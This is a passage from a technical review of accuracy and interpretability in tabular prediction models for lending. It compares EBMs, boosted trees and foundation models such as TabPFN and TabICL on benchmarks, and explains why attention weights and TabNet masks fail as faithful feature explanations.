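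The finding that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability contradicts the belief that only an opaque model can be accurate. It is still compatible with an opaque model being somewhat better on average, or much better on a few datasets. The study is good evidence about additive models and the opaque methods of its time, but Kruschel and colleagues submitted it in September 2024, before the foundation models now at the top of TabArena existed.

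Billa and colleagues ran a larger study of transparent methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for binary classification. They count sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, with four appearing in both groups. The study can show which transparent model should represent the family in the comparison, but not how much accuracy a transparent model gives up, because it includes no boosted trees or foundation models.

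For regression, the EBM ranked first on its own, followed by IGANN, polynomial regression with a LASSO penalty, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Linear models, single trees and nearest-neighbour methods ranked lower. When Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, the EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not significant. They also tested the methods on a range of label values missing from the training data, and the EBM, IGANN and symbolic regression still performed best.

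For classification, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods overlapped too much to rank reliably. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would do best from properties of the dataset, such as its size and class balance, and mostly failed. A lender predicting a yes-or-no outcome should therefore try several transparent models before concluding that transparency sacrifices much accuracy. The overlap is also roughly what we would expect from Rudin's argument, at least among simple models.

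### The EBM on TabArena

*TabArena* is more useful for measuring the gap because it runs the same tests on an EBM, boosted trees and foundation models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, datasets that didn't come from a real prediction task, and those with leaks they could not undo. They also required tasks suited to a random split and training sets of 500 to 250,000 rows.

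Erickson and colleagues test every model on the same splits. They repeat three-fold cross-validation ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones. For most tunable models, including the EBM, they try the default configuration and 200 random ones, allowing up to an hour for each configuration on each split. Most foundation models run without tuning.

The leaderboard's Elo ratings convert directly into expected win rates. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

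P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means that A should win about 91% of the time. In the October standings, LightGBM's 156-point lead after tuning and ensembling implies that it beats the EBM on about 71% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular, the leading foundation model, is 703 points ahead of the EBM and should win about 98% of the time. The EBM is 58th of 99 entries, though many of these are the same model with different tuning.

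Elo ignores the size of each win, but TabArena's other measure, improvability, takes account of it. For each dataset it is

(model's error − lowest error of any model)/(model's error)

where the error for two-class problems is 1 − AUROC. If the best model has an AUROC of 0.80 and the EBM has 0.78, the EBM's improvability is 0.02/0.22, or about 9%. Lower is better. Cheng and colleagues, whose own TabAbax model is one of the 99 entries, give these figures:

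| Model | Elo, classification | Improvability | Elo, regression | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 | 14.0% | 1,807 | 4.9% |
| TabICLv2 | 1,571 | 14.6% | 1,688 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,416 | 19.3% | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |

The EBM is less than three percentage points behind LightGBM in classification and about six points behind in regression, so a company predicting the size of insurance claims has more reason to worry than one predicting defaults. The gap to the foundation models is wider in both cases.

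Linear models, the other transparent option, do far worse than the EBM. Even after tuning and ensembling, their average improvability across all 51 datasets is 33.8% (lower is better), compared with 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. Replacing a linear model with an EBM therefore gives about four-fifths of the improvement that LightGBM would give, but less than half of what Kumo-Tabular would. Rudin's claim holds up fairly well for the boosted trees of 2019, but much less well for the best models of 2026.

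On a dataset where the best model has an AUROC of 0.80, the average classification figures in the table correspond roughly to AUROCs of 0.743 for the EBM, 0.752 for LightGBM and 0.767 for TabPFN-3. The differences on a typical loan dataset are probably smaller. Improvability is relative, so an increase in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as 50%, and datasets that are easy to predict can dominate the average. Each model is also compared with whichever of the 99 entries did best on each dataset, which nobody could have known in advance.

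### How firm the rankings are

The top-ranked models for tabular prediction change quickly. *TabICLv2* reports that on two large benchmarks, TabArena and TALENT, its untuned model beat a tuned and ensembled version of TabPFN-2.5 that its developers had fine-tuned on real data. By October 2026, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 were tied on TabArena at 1,561 points.

*TabPFN-3* (2026), a May report by the company Prior Labs on its own model, gives a win rate of about 80% on TabArena against tuned and ensembled boosted trees. The model also had the best average rank on 274 TALENT datasets. At that point it beat every other model that needed only one pass through the network, but five months later it was 12th on TabArena.

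Oh examined how reliable such leads are, using results from December 2025. For each pair among the top 20 entries, Oh checked whether the one with the better average score had a lead that was more than negligible relative to its variation across datasets, won on more than 60% of datasets, and would stay ahead if a fifth of the datasets were removed. Depending on the type of task, 58% to 61% of pairs failed at least one check. In two-class problems, the top two entries differed by only 0.0001 in average AUROC.

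So a lender shouldn't read much into a foundation model's exact rank near the top. The EBM's deficit is harder to dismiss, because the confidence interval for its overall rating (about 1,215 to 1,290) doesn't overlap with LightGBM's (about 1,384 to 1,437).

### Later applicants, new hospitals and large tables

All of TabArena's tasks suit random splits, so it leaves out the conditions under which many lenders and hospitals work. BeyondArena covers 142 datasets, including some that require training on the past and testing on the future, and others that require predictions for groups absent from the training data. The datasets have between 100 and about a million training rows.

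On the full benchmark, the three foundation models that *Beyond IID* tested did best on small tables with random splits. They trailed tuned trees and conventional neural networks on large tables, tables with many columns, and tables that needed to be split by time or group. These categories overlap. Of the datasets with a time split, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. When the analysis considered size and the other properties together and included TabPFN-3, only having more than 100,000 training rows and having groups were still significantly associated with weaker results for foundation models. A medium-sized bank predicting next year's defaults therefore has no particular reason to expect a foundation model to fail.

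The results for large tables conflict. *TabPFN-3* reports that its model beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 datasets with between 100,000 and a million rows. *Beyond IID* found that TabPFN-3 fell far behind on the 22 largest datasets in its own benchmark. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers, so commercial rivalry can't explain the disagreement. The choice of datasets may explain part of it. Prior Labs tested only tables with at most 200 features, and its report acknowledges that the model's early compression of each row can become a bottleneck when a table has many rows and many columns. BeyondArena also included strong conventional neural networks, whereas Prior Labs mainly compared its model with boosted trees and TabICLv2.

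Newer models have reduced the deficit. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model ranks first overall on BeyondArena, although tuned and ensembled neural networks still lead on large, grouped and time-split data. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, the model matches the best older methods on both grouped and time-split tasks. The grouped results need care because, on some tasks, the TabPFN models could see the column identifying each row's group, which BeyondArena normally removes from those tasks. Kumo-Tabular also leads BeyondArena in the October standings, but its expected win rate there against tuned and ensembled LightGBM is about 83%, compared with 96% on TabArena.

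Neither *Beyond IID* nor the October BeyondArena standings include an EBM. The only additive models in either are linear, and they finish near the bottom. So the benchmark whose tasks look most like lending has no result for the strongest transparent model, and a lender has to measure the accuracy gap on its own data.

### When to expect a gap

A large accuracy gap is most likely when the outcome depends on three or more features acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models lose accuracy on datasets dominated by these interactions. A lender can easily test for them by fitting boosted trees with increasing depth limits. Trees with one level of splits can represent only single-feature effects, two levels can add pairs, and three can add triples. If the error on held-out applicants stops falling after two levels, an EBM with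 enough pair terms should come close to the accuracy of unrestricted trees. If the error keeps falling, some of the trees' accuracy comes from interactions that the EBM cannot represent.

Small tables can also produce a gap, because an EBM has to learn every curve from the rows it is given, while a foundation model has already trained on many other tables and needs fewer examples to recognise a familiar pattern. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on small datasets, but that does not settle how they compare with pretrained networks. Erickson and colleagues and *Beyond IID* both found that foundation models dominated on small data. A hospital with 400 patients would also have the most difficulty measuring the difference, since its confidence interval would be very wide.

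The accuracy gap should be small when one feature provides most of the predictive information. In their regression tests, Billa and colleagues found that all the transparent methods performed similarly when a single feature correlated strongly with the label. The gap should also be small when the labels are noisy. If most loan defaults follow from job losses and illnesses that no column records, every model soon reaches the same limit on accuracy. Pretraining may even be a slight handicap on such data. Cheng and colleagues, like the TabICLv2 team, discard synthetic training tables whose labels are too hard to predict. They warn that their model may therefore do worse on real data with weak signals, and say that many real datasets are like this.

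## Embeddings and attention over features

A lender that finds a worthwhile accuracy gap on its own applicants next needs to know which steps of the more accurate model would be hard to explain. FT-Transformer is a good place to start because it is small and trains on one table at a time. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, adapted it from the transformer, the design behind language models. It had the best average rank of the neural networks they compared across eleven datasets, although tuned gradient-boosted trees still clearly beat it on three. Foundation models now top the leaderboards, but many of them also use feature attention and present the same difficulties.

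### From four values to four vectors

FT-Transformer first converts each of the applicant's values to an embedding. For a numerical feature the formula is

T_j = b_j + x_j W_j

where x_j is the value, and b_j and W_j are learned vectors of d numbers each. Suppose that d is 3, and that the network has learned W = (2, −1, 0.4) and b = (0.1, 0.5, 0) for the debt ratio. A debt ratio of 0.45 then becomes (1, 0.05, 0.18). Real embeddings are longer, and the lender normally rescales the column first. For a categorical feature, the network looks up a learned vector for each category. If the lender added a column for housing, "renting" and "owning" would each have their own.

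With this formula, all possible debt ratios lie on one straight line in the embedding space, which can make sudden changes in risk hard to learn. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, proposed a piecewise-linear encoding that divides the feature's range into bins and computes one number for each. The number is 1 if the value lies above the bin and 0 if it lies below. Inside a bin that runs from b_{t−1} to b_t, it is

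e_t = (x − b_{t−1})/(b_t − b_{t−1})

With bins of 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80%, a debt ratio of 45% becomes (1, 1, 0.25, 0). A linear layer then gives each bin its own vector, so the embedding is v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + 0.25v₃. The bin edges come from quantiles or from a small decision tree that uses only this feature and the label. Unlike scorecards and EBMs, which also use bins, this encoding distinguishes debt ratios of 41% and 59% even when both fall in the same bin.

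The same paper tests periodic embeddings, which are sines and cosines of the value at learned frequencies. These embeddings were more accurate on average, but Gorishniy and colleagues describe the piecewise-linear version as the simple and interpretable one.

The model could still be transparent at this point, since each embedding depends on a single column. If the network multiplied each embedding by a fixed vector and added up the results, it would be an additive model. With piecewise-linear encoding, its shape functions would be connected straight segments that a validator could plot.

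The model becomes harder to interpret when the network mixes the embeddings, which it can do without attention. Gorishniy and colleagues concatenated the embeddings and fed them to a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers. With good embeddings, it often performed about as well as the attention-based models. A lender could therefore avoid attention and lose little accuracy, but the model would be no easier to interpret, because a fully connected layer combines all the columns at once.

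### Where the columns stop being separable

FT-Transformer adds a fifth vector to the applicant's four. This vector, a summary token, belongs to no column and starts with the same learned numbers for every applicant. Several attention layers update all five vectors, and the network then makes its prediction from the final state of the summary token.

Each layer multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that vector i gives to vector j is

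a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

and the layer's output for vector i is Σ_j a_ij v_j. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

In the first layer, the summary token's query is the same for every applicant, so the numerator for the debt ratio depends on the debt ratio alone. But the denominator adds up the scores of all the columns. The example below shows the summary token's weights for the applicant, and for someone identical with no missed payments:

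| Vector | Score, two missed payments | Weight | Score, none missed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Debt ratio | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Missed payments | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Income | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Account age | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 |

The weight on the debt ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.25 although the debt ratio hasn't changed. The debt ratio's effect therefore depends on missed payments, and likewise on income and account age. An EBM would need a pair term to represent this kind of dependence, and a validator could inspect that term as a heat map. In the transformer, one division makes all four features interact, and the model has no separate term for the validator to inspect.

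In the first layer, the value vector for the debt ratio contains only the debt ratio, and with the attention weights held fixed, the layer's output is a sum of one part per column. By the second layer, the vector in the debt ratio's position also contains portions of the other columns, and a small nonlinear network has transformed the mixture. The second layer's queries, keys and values therefore all depend on all four features, so a weight on the debt ratio's position in that layer is not a weight on the debt ratio alone.

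### Why a weight is not a contribution

An attention weight measures only how much of a value vector enters the average, and the vectors can differ greatly in size. The weights are convenient to use as an explanation, since they sum to 1 and the model computes them anyway, but they can rank features wrongly. Suppose the summary token gives a weight of 0.9 to account age and 0.1 to missed payments, and their value vectors would change the risk score by 0.1 and 5 respectively at full weight. Account age contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and missed payments contribute 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A lender that took its reasons from the weights would tell the applicant that account age mattered most, although missed payments contributed more than five times as much.

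The weights are also always positive, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. If missed payments had a value of −5 instead, they would lower the score by 0.5 with the same weight of 0.1. An applicant therefore can't tell from the weights alone what counted against them.

Real models use several attention heads per layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. Averaging the attention weights across heads can hide opposing effects. Suppose two heads both give the debt ratio a weight of 0.8, but the first adds 0.4 to the score and the second subtracts 0.4. Although the average weight is 0.8, the net contribution to the score is zero. Averaging also treats all heads as equally important. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) develops a way to measure how much each head contributes, but tests it on only one architecture,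 TransTab.

Residual connections cause a different problem. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so information can persist without receiving further attention. If the summary token attends to missed payments in the first layer but not in the next two, they may still determine the prediction, even though averaging the attention weights over the three layers would make them look minor. Information can also reach the summary token indirectly. If the first layer mixes information about missed payments into the debt ratio's position, and the summary token attends to that position in the second, the attention map will attribute their influence to the debt ratio.

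Attention can also change a lot between layers. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) examined TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, on data with two informative features and a number of random ones. Attention was mainly on the label in layer 3, spread across the features in the middle layers, and narrowed to the two informative ones by layer 12. The model predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.974. Looking only at the last layer would have identified the right features here, while averaging over layers would have made them stand out less clearly. A lender doesn't know in advance which features in its data are informative, so it can't tell which layer to trust.

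### Following attention through several layers

Some methods try to trace attention through the whole network instead of averaging it. In *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023) first sort the columns into groups by hand. For instance, they sort the twelve features of their forest dataset into five groups, such as soil types and distances. They then train a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, and train a second, "student" transformer to imitate its predictions. The student has four layers with one head each, so there is no need to average over heads.

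They then draw a graph with one node for each group at each layer and weight each link by the student's attention. A path's score is the product of its weights, so links of 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.4. If a link with weight a has length −log(a), the shortest path has the highest product, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it. The group where this path starts becomes the explanation. To find a second group, they delete that starting point and search again.

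This method accounts for indirect paths between positions, which an average over layers misses. But it scores each feature only by its strongest path. If one path from missed payments scores 0.30 and three paths from debt ratio score 0.20 each, the method ranks missed payments first, although the paths from debt ratio total 0.60. The scores also come from attention weights alone, so they still don't reflect the size or sign of the values.

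A lender would also have reason for caution because the explanation describes the student rather than the teacher it imitates. Two networks can make similar predictions from different features, as in Rudin's example of race and criminal history. The lender could deploy the student itself, but then the student's accuracy is what matters. Treviño Gavito and colleagues acknowledge that they aim for a plausible, "but not necessarily faithful" rationale.

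### Attention as a ranking of features

Attention may still be good enough for a rough ranking of features over a whole dataset. In their 2021 paper, Gorishniy and colleagues tested this by averaging the summary token's attention over all heads, layers and training rows:

p = (1/n) Σ_i p_i, where p_i = (1/(heads × layers)) Σ_{h,l} p_ihl

They compared the result with permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts. Across eight datasets, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 and averaged 0.84. For integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a reference input, the correlation with permutation importance ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 and averaged 0.74. Attention had the higher correlation on five of the eight datasets.

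As Gorishniy and colleagues point out, these figures don't show that attention agrees with integrated gradients, because each method could match the permutation ranking in different places. They recommend attention mainly because it takes little compute. It needs one pass through the model per row, whereas permutation importance needs one pass for each feature plus one more.

A correlation of 0.84 is useful to a developer deciding which of 100 columns are worth maintaining. But a lender can't use a ranking of columns across all applicants to explain why it refused one of them.

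An attention map can also leave columns out. TabTransformer, an earlier model, sends only the categorical features through its attention layers and joins the numerical ones to the result. All four of the example applicant's features are numerical, so none of them would appear in the attention map.

Researchers still use attention as an importance score. *TabOmics* (2026) presents a foundation model for gene data with very many columns, and scores each gene by how strongly the label tokens attend to it. Because such weights are not necessarily faithful, the paper tests them on synthetic tables where the informative features are known, and checks how stable the gene rankings are on cancer data. A biologist who uses the scores to choose genes for an experiment will later find out whether they were wrong, but an applicant refused by a model may never learn that its scores were misleading.

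*CVTA* (2026), which studies irregular time series, provides some evidence in favour of attention. It removes the three variables with the highest weights, rescales the remaining weights and measures the change in prediction error. It then does the same for the three variables with the lowest weights, whose removal has almost no effect. *CVTA* concludes that the weights are faithful. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between rankings because the test changes the model's calculation directly. But it can only show that highly weighted variables matter more as a group, not that a weight of 0.4 means twice the contribution of a weight of 0.2. The result also comes from a time-series model that differs considerably from FT-Transformer.

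### TabNet's masks

TabNet takes a different approach, which is to select features before processing them. Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, designed it to work through a row in several steps, a little like a decision tree. At each step, the model multiplies the features by a mask of weights that sum to 1:

M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h_i(a[i−1]))

Here a[i−1] is information from the previous step, and h_i is a small learned network. Sparsemax is a variant of softmax that can produce exact zeros, so a step can ignore some features completely. The factor P tracks how much earlier steps have used each feature. It is the product of (γ − M) over those steps, where γ is a setting of 1 or more. With γ = 1, a feature with a mask of 1 in the first step gets P = 0 and can't appear again. Higher values of γ allow more reuse.

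A nonlinear network then processes the masked features and splits its output into two parts. One part helps choose the next step's mask. To make the prediction, TabNet sets the negative entries of the other part, d[i], to zero, sums the results over all steps, and applies a final linear layer.

To get one score per feature, Arık and Pfister weight each step's mask by η[i], the sum of the positive entries of d[i], and rescale the totals so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the model scores the applicant in two steps, with η = 3 for the first and η = 1 for the second:

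| Feature | Mask, step 1 | Mask, step 2 | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Missed payments | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Income | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Account age | 0 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

For missed payments, the calculation is (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.35.

The masks are more informative than ordinary attention weights because they act directly on the original columns, before the model has mixed them. But like attention weights, they don't measure how much each feature contributes to the prediction. Arık and Pfister acknowledge that a mask would equal the feature's importance only if the processing within the step were linear, which it isn't. Their weighting of the steps also leaves out the final linear layer, so a step with a large η can have little effect on the prediction if that layer gives its outputs little weight. Nor does a large η show whether the step raised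 or lowered the predicted risk.

A feature with a mask of zero at every step could still influence which other features the model selects, because the model computes the first mask from the whole unmasked row. This qualifies Arık and Pfister's argument that a feature with a mask of zero should not contribute to the decision.

The best evidence that TabNet's masks identify relevant features comes from synthetic data. Arık and Pfister used six datasets in which they knew the relevant features. In Syn2, the label depends only on features 3 to 6. In Syn4, the value of feature 11 determines whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. The masks were almost entirely zero for the irrelevant features in both datasets, and in Syn4 they also selected feature 11. TabNet also predicted better than a network that used all the features. On Syn4, its AUROC was 0.776, compared with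 0.558 for that network.

The published pictures of the masks come from models trained on 10 million rows, but the accuracy results come from models trained on 10,000. Arık and Pfister explain in a footnote that they used more data to get sharper masks. Most lenders have fewer than 10 million labelled loans, so their masks would probably be less clear.

The evidence from real data is weaker. On a mushroom dataset where smell alone predicts whether a mushroom is edible with over 98.5% accuracy, TabNet gave smell an importance score of 43%, while other explanation methods gave it less than 30%. Arık and Pfister take the higher score as a good sign, but a model can use other features that carry the same information, so smell's predictive power doesn't show how much TabNet relied on it. They also describe TabNet's feature ranking on Adult Income as consistent with established methods. All the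 methods ranked age first, but TabNet ranked marital status ninth, while SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked it second.

### Sharper masks

Later work found that TabNet's masks were often too diffuse to be useful. In *InterpreTabNet*, Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) show masks for Adult Income that spread across many features and overlap from step to step. Even when they reduced the model to two steps, it used every feature. A loan officer given such a mask would see a score for every column instead of a short list of reasons. Si, Cheng and colleagues also found that TabTransformer's attention weights were dense.

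InterpreTabNet instead draws its masks at random from a distribution that favours selecting a single feature, and its training objective rewards differences between the masks of different steps. The setting r_M controls the size of this reward. Si and colleagues found that high values made the masks clear rather than diffuse, but lowered accuracy. They choose r_M by searching for a value that meets targets for mask readability while keeping accuracy competitive.

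Whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on the dataset. InterpreTabNet was more accurate than TabNet on four of seven datasets, including Adult Income (87.4% against 85.6%). It was less accurate on the other three, including customer churn (73.0% against 76.2%) and mushrooms (96.6% against 99.9%).

Si and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning which of five figures was best for identifying the important features. Thirteen chose InterpreTabNet's and three chose TabNet's. This is evidence that the masks are easy to read, but human approval does not test faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. The training objective would make the masks look distinct whether or not they were faithful. The synthetic tests are more relevant to faithfulness, and in them InterpreTabNet's masks put more emphasis than TabNet's on the features that generated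 the label.

The name is confusing because Wa, Lu and Wang (2023) had already used it for another modification of TabNet in *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*. They tested their version on the credit card records of 30,000 customers in Taiwan and proposed a measure of how stable a model's feature importances are. Stability is desirable in the reasons a lender gives, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

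### One-feature networks beside the transformer

A more recent proposal, NAMformer, adds a readable part to the transformer instead of trying to interpret the attention. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, presented it at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. The model keeps the whole of FT-Transformer and attaches a small network to each feature's embedding before the mixing begins. Its prediction is

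g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(ε_j) + G(Ξ)

where ε_j is the raw embedding of feature j, f_j is that feature's own network, and Ξ stands for the embeddings after the attention layers. The first two terms form a neural additive model. G is the output of the transformer.

The design relies on the raw embeddings preserving the original feature values. To check this, Thielmann and colleagues trained models on California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices, then fitted decision trees to recover each feature from its embedding before and after the attention layers. Before the attention layers, the trees recovered the features almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be perfect) for every embedding size they tried.

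That result is reassuring but unsurprising, since the raw embedding is a simple function of one number. For explanation, it matters more that the raw embedding is computed from that number alone. A mixed embedding might still allow an accurate reconstruction of the debt ratio, but a curve fitted to it could also reflect income.

The transformer could also learn the whole prediction, so that the small networks contribute nothing. NAMformer counters this with feature dropout, which randomly removes whole terms from the sum during training, so the remaining terms have to predict without them. Thielmann and colleagues derive a bound on the error in each curve, but the argument for a given curve depends on draws in which dropout removes every other term, including G. With the four features and 10% dropout rate of their simulations, this would happen about once in 11,000 draws, and with the 23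 features of their credit dataset it would practically never happen.

Their simulations are therefore more convincing than the bound. The simulations generated labels from a sum of separate effects plus the product of all the features, and measured how well each model recovered the separate effects. With four effects, NAMformer with piecewise-linear encoding had an average R² of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for a neural additive model and 0.53 for an EBM. With nine effects, the figures were 0.76, 0.51 and 0.33. R² varied a lot between effects. The EBM's standard deviation across the four effects was 0.76, which suggests that it recovered some of them well and at least one very badly.

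On accuracy, Thielmann and colleagues compared NAMformer with an FT-Transformer that had the same settings, and found no significant difference on eight datasets. The picture was less even after they tuned each model separately:

| Dataset and measure | FT-Transformer | NAMformer | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Sales, squared error | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.201 |
| Diamonds, squared error | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
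| California Housing, squared error | 0.184 | 0.173 | 0.194 |
| Adult Income, AUROC | 0.915 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| FICO credit data, AUROC | 0.777 | 0.780 | 0.783 |

NAMformer's error on House Sales is a third higher than FT-Transformer's, so the paper's claim of identical performance is too strong. NAMformer does beat FT-Transformer on three of the five datasets in the table.

Over 15 datasets, NAMformer's average rank was significantly better than that of the EBM with pairs. Thielmann and colleagues class it as an interpretable model, but it isn't transparent in the sense used here because nobody can read G. G takes all the features as input and can contain any interaction among them. It can also contain part of a single feature's effect, so even the curve for debt ratio may be incomplete.

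Suppose that NAMformer scores the example applicant as follows:

| Term | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 |
| Debt ratio | +0.2 |
| Missed payments | +0.3 |
| Income | −0.4 |
| Account age | +0.1 |
| Joint term G | +1.0 |
| **Total** | **−0.8** |

Without G, the total would be −1.8 and the probability of default 14%, just below the lender's cut-off of 15%. With G, the probability is 31%, and the lender refuses the loan. The readable terms are exact, but they don't explain the refusal, which is due to G. To explain it, the lender would need a post-hoc attribution for G, with the usual uncertainty of such methods.

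How often this happens depends on the data. A lender could remove G, rescore its past applicants and count the decisions that change. If very few change, the lender may as well drop the transformer and use an additive model. If many change, the readable curves describe only a small part of what the model does. On K8, a regression dataset in the comparison, the best model that used only single-feature curves, an EBM without pair terms, had a squared error of 0.411. Adding pair terms lowered the error only to 0.409, but NAMformer reached 0.108, so much of its accuracy there probably came from the joint term, which the curves don't show.

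The FICO data, which cover 10,459 credit applicants, are closer to the lender's problem. On these data, NAMformer's AUROC was 0.003 lower than that of the EBM with pairs, which has no hidden term.

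## Attention over other rows

Once a lender has trained FT-Transformer or NAMformer, an applicant's score depends only on the applicant's own values and the trained parameters. The lender could delete the training records without changing the score. A model with row attention also uses other people's records for each prediction, so an explanation of the score has to account for those records.

### SAINT

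SAINT (Somepalli, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) is an early model of this kind. It first applies feature attention, as in FT-Transformer. It then joins all of a row's embeddings into one long vector and applies the same softmax formula with rows in place of columns. Each row takes a weighted average over the other rows in its batch, the group of rows the software processes together. Somepalli and colleagues compare this to nearest-neighbour classification with a learned distance. If an applicant's income is missing, for example, the model can use the incomes of similar applicants.

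SAINT is only loosely comparable to a nearest-neighbour method, because it receives the other rows' features but not their labels. A nearest-neighbour method could show that three of the five most similar applicants defaulted. SAINT mixes the features of similar applicants into the vector of the applicant being scored, and later layers turn the result into a score.

The same applicant can also get a different score in a different batch. Somepalli and colleagues found that performance changed little as they varied the batch size from 32 to 256. But performance is measured over many rows, so AUROC could stay steady even if some applicants moved across the lender's cut-off depending on who else was in the batch.

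Somepalli and colleagues argue that a single-stage model's attention maps reveal which features and rows it uses, but their own results give some reason for doubt. On images of handwritten digits, the full model attended mostly to examples of 1, 2, 3 and 8, while a variant with only row attention attended mostly to 0, 2, 6 and 7. Both were about 98% accurate, so they agreed on nearly every image despite attending to largely different examples. A row's attention weight, like a column's, also doesn't show the size or direction of the row's contribution.

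### TabPFN and TabICL

Tabular foundation models also take the labels of past rows as input. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN v2, which treats the label as one more column, with a placeholder for the new applicant's label. Every cell has its own embedding, so 10,000 past applicants with four features each produce about 50,000 vectors.

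Prior Labs describes a model that alternates between attention among the cells in each row and attention from each cell to the cells in the same column of the labelled rows. After twelve blocks, a small network converts the placeholder's vector into probabilities. New applicants attend only to labelled rows, so their scores don't depend on the other applicants in the batch, unlike in SAINT.

Keeping a vector for every cell is computationally demanding on large tables, so *TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compresses each row before comparing rows. Its column stage embeds a value x as wx + b, a formula like FT-Transformer's. FT-Transformer learns w and b for each column by training on the lender's table, whereas TabICL computes them from the values in the column. TabICL therefore embeds a debt ratio of 45% differently in a table where most people have 20% than in one where most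 have 50%.

The row stage uses feature attention to compress each applicant's embeddings into a single vector of 512 numbers. In the in-context stage, TabICL adds an encoding of the label to each past applicant's vector, and twelve layers of row attention compare the new applicant with the past ones. The columns no longer exist as separate vectors in this last stage, so its attention maps can show which past applicants mattered but not which features.

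*TabICLv2* keeps the three stages but adds label information in the first, so the embedding of a past applicant's debt ratio also depends on whether that person defaulted. *TabPFN-3* adopted the same overall design. *Thinking in Depth* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides recent models into two families. One keeps separate cells or features and includes models such as TabPFN v2. The other compresses rows first and includes TabICL, TabPFN-3 and Google's TabFM.

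### No formula for the lender's table

An EBM gives the lender a set of curves, and even FT-Transformer gives it parameters fitted to its applicants. TabPFN's parameters stay fixed, so everything it has learned about one lender's customers is in the vectors it computes from the context, which is the set of past applicants.

If the lender freezes the context and the software settings, the model's prediction depends only on the new applicant's four values. A validator can then vary the debt ratio and plot how the prediction changes, as with any opaque model. TabPFN-3 can also store its intermediate results for the past applicants instead of recomputing them for each new one. This store is the closest thing the lender has to a fitted model. For a million rows, it takes about 7 gigabytes for each of the model runs that TabPFN-3 averages.

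A lender will want to add last month's outcomes, correct mistakes and remove old records. When it makes these changes to TabPFN's context, it can only compare predictions before and after, whereas with a refitted EBM it can also plot the new curves over the old ones.

Small changes to the context can reduce accuracy if they affect certain rows. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, flipped the labels of the past rows that were closest, on average, to all the others. Across 24 datasets, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFN v2 and 3.3 for TabICLv2, substantially more than for a conventional neural network retrained on the same labels. Few banks are likely to face this exact attack, but a coding error that affects a very common type of borrower could do similar damage.

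Pretraining also influences the score. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) examines simple one-feature tables and finds a decision boundary biased below 0.5. The paper suggests that TabPFN had learned to expect right-skewed features, with many low values and a few high ones. An applicant near the lender's cut-off could therefore fall on the wrong side because of an assumption that came from synthetic tables and has no basis in the lender's records.

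### Attention maps that don't match the columns

TabPFN v2 still has feature attention, so a lender could try to read feature importance from it, with the same caveats as for FT-Transformer, but preprocessing makes this harder. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) explains that TabPFN v2 by default groups features, adds features computed from the data, and may remove others. The groups are pairs, so debt ratio and missed payments might share one vector, and a large weight on that vector could be due to either. TabPFN-3 groups each feature with two others, so if there were only four features, every group would contain three of them.

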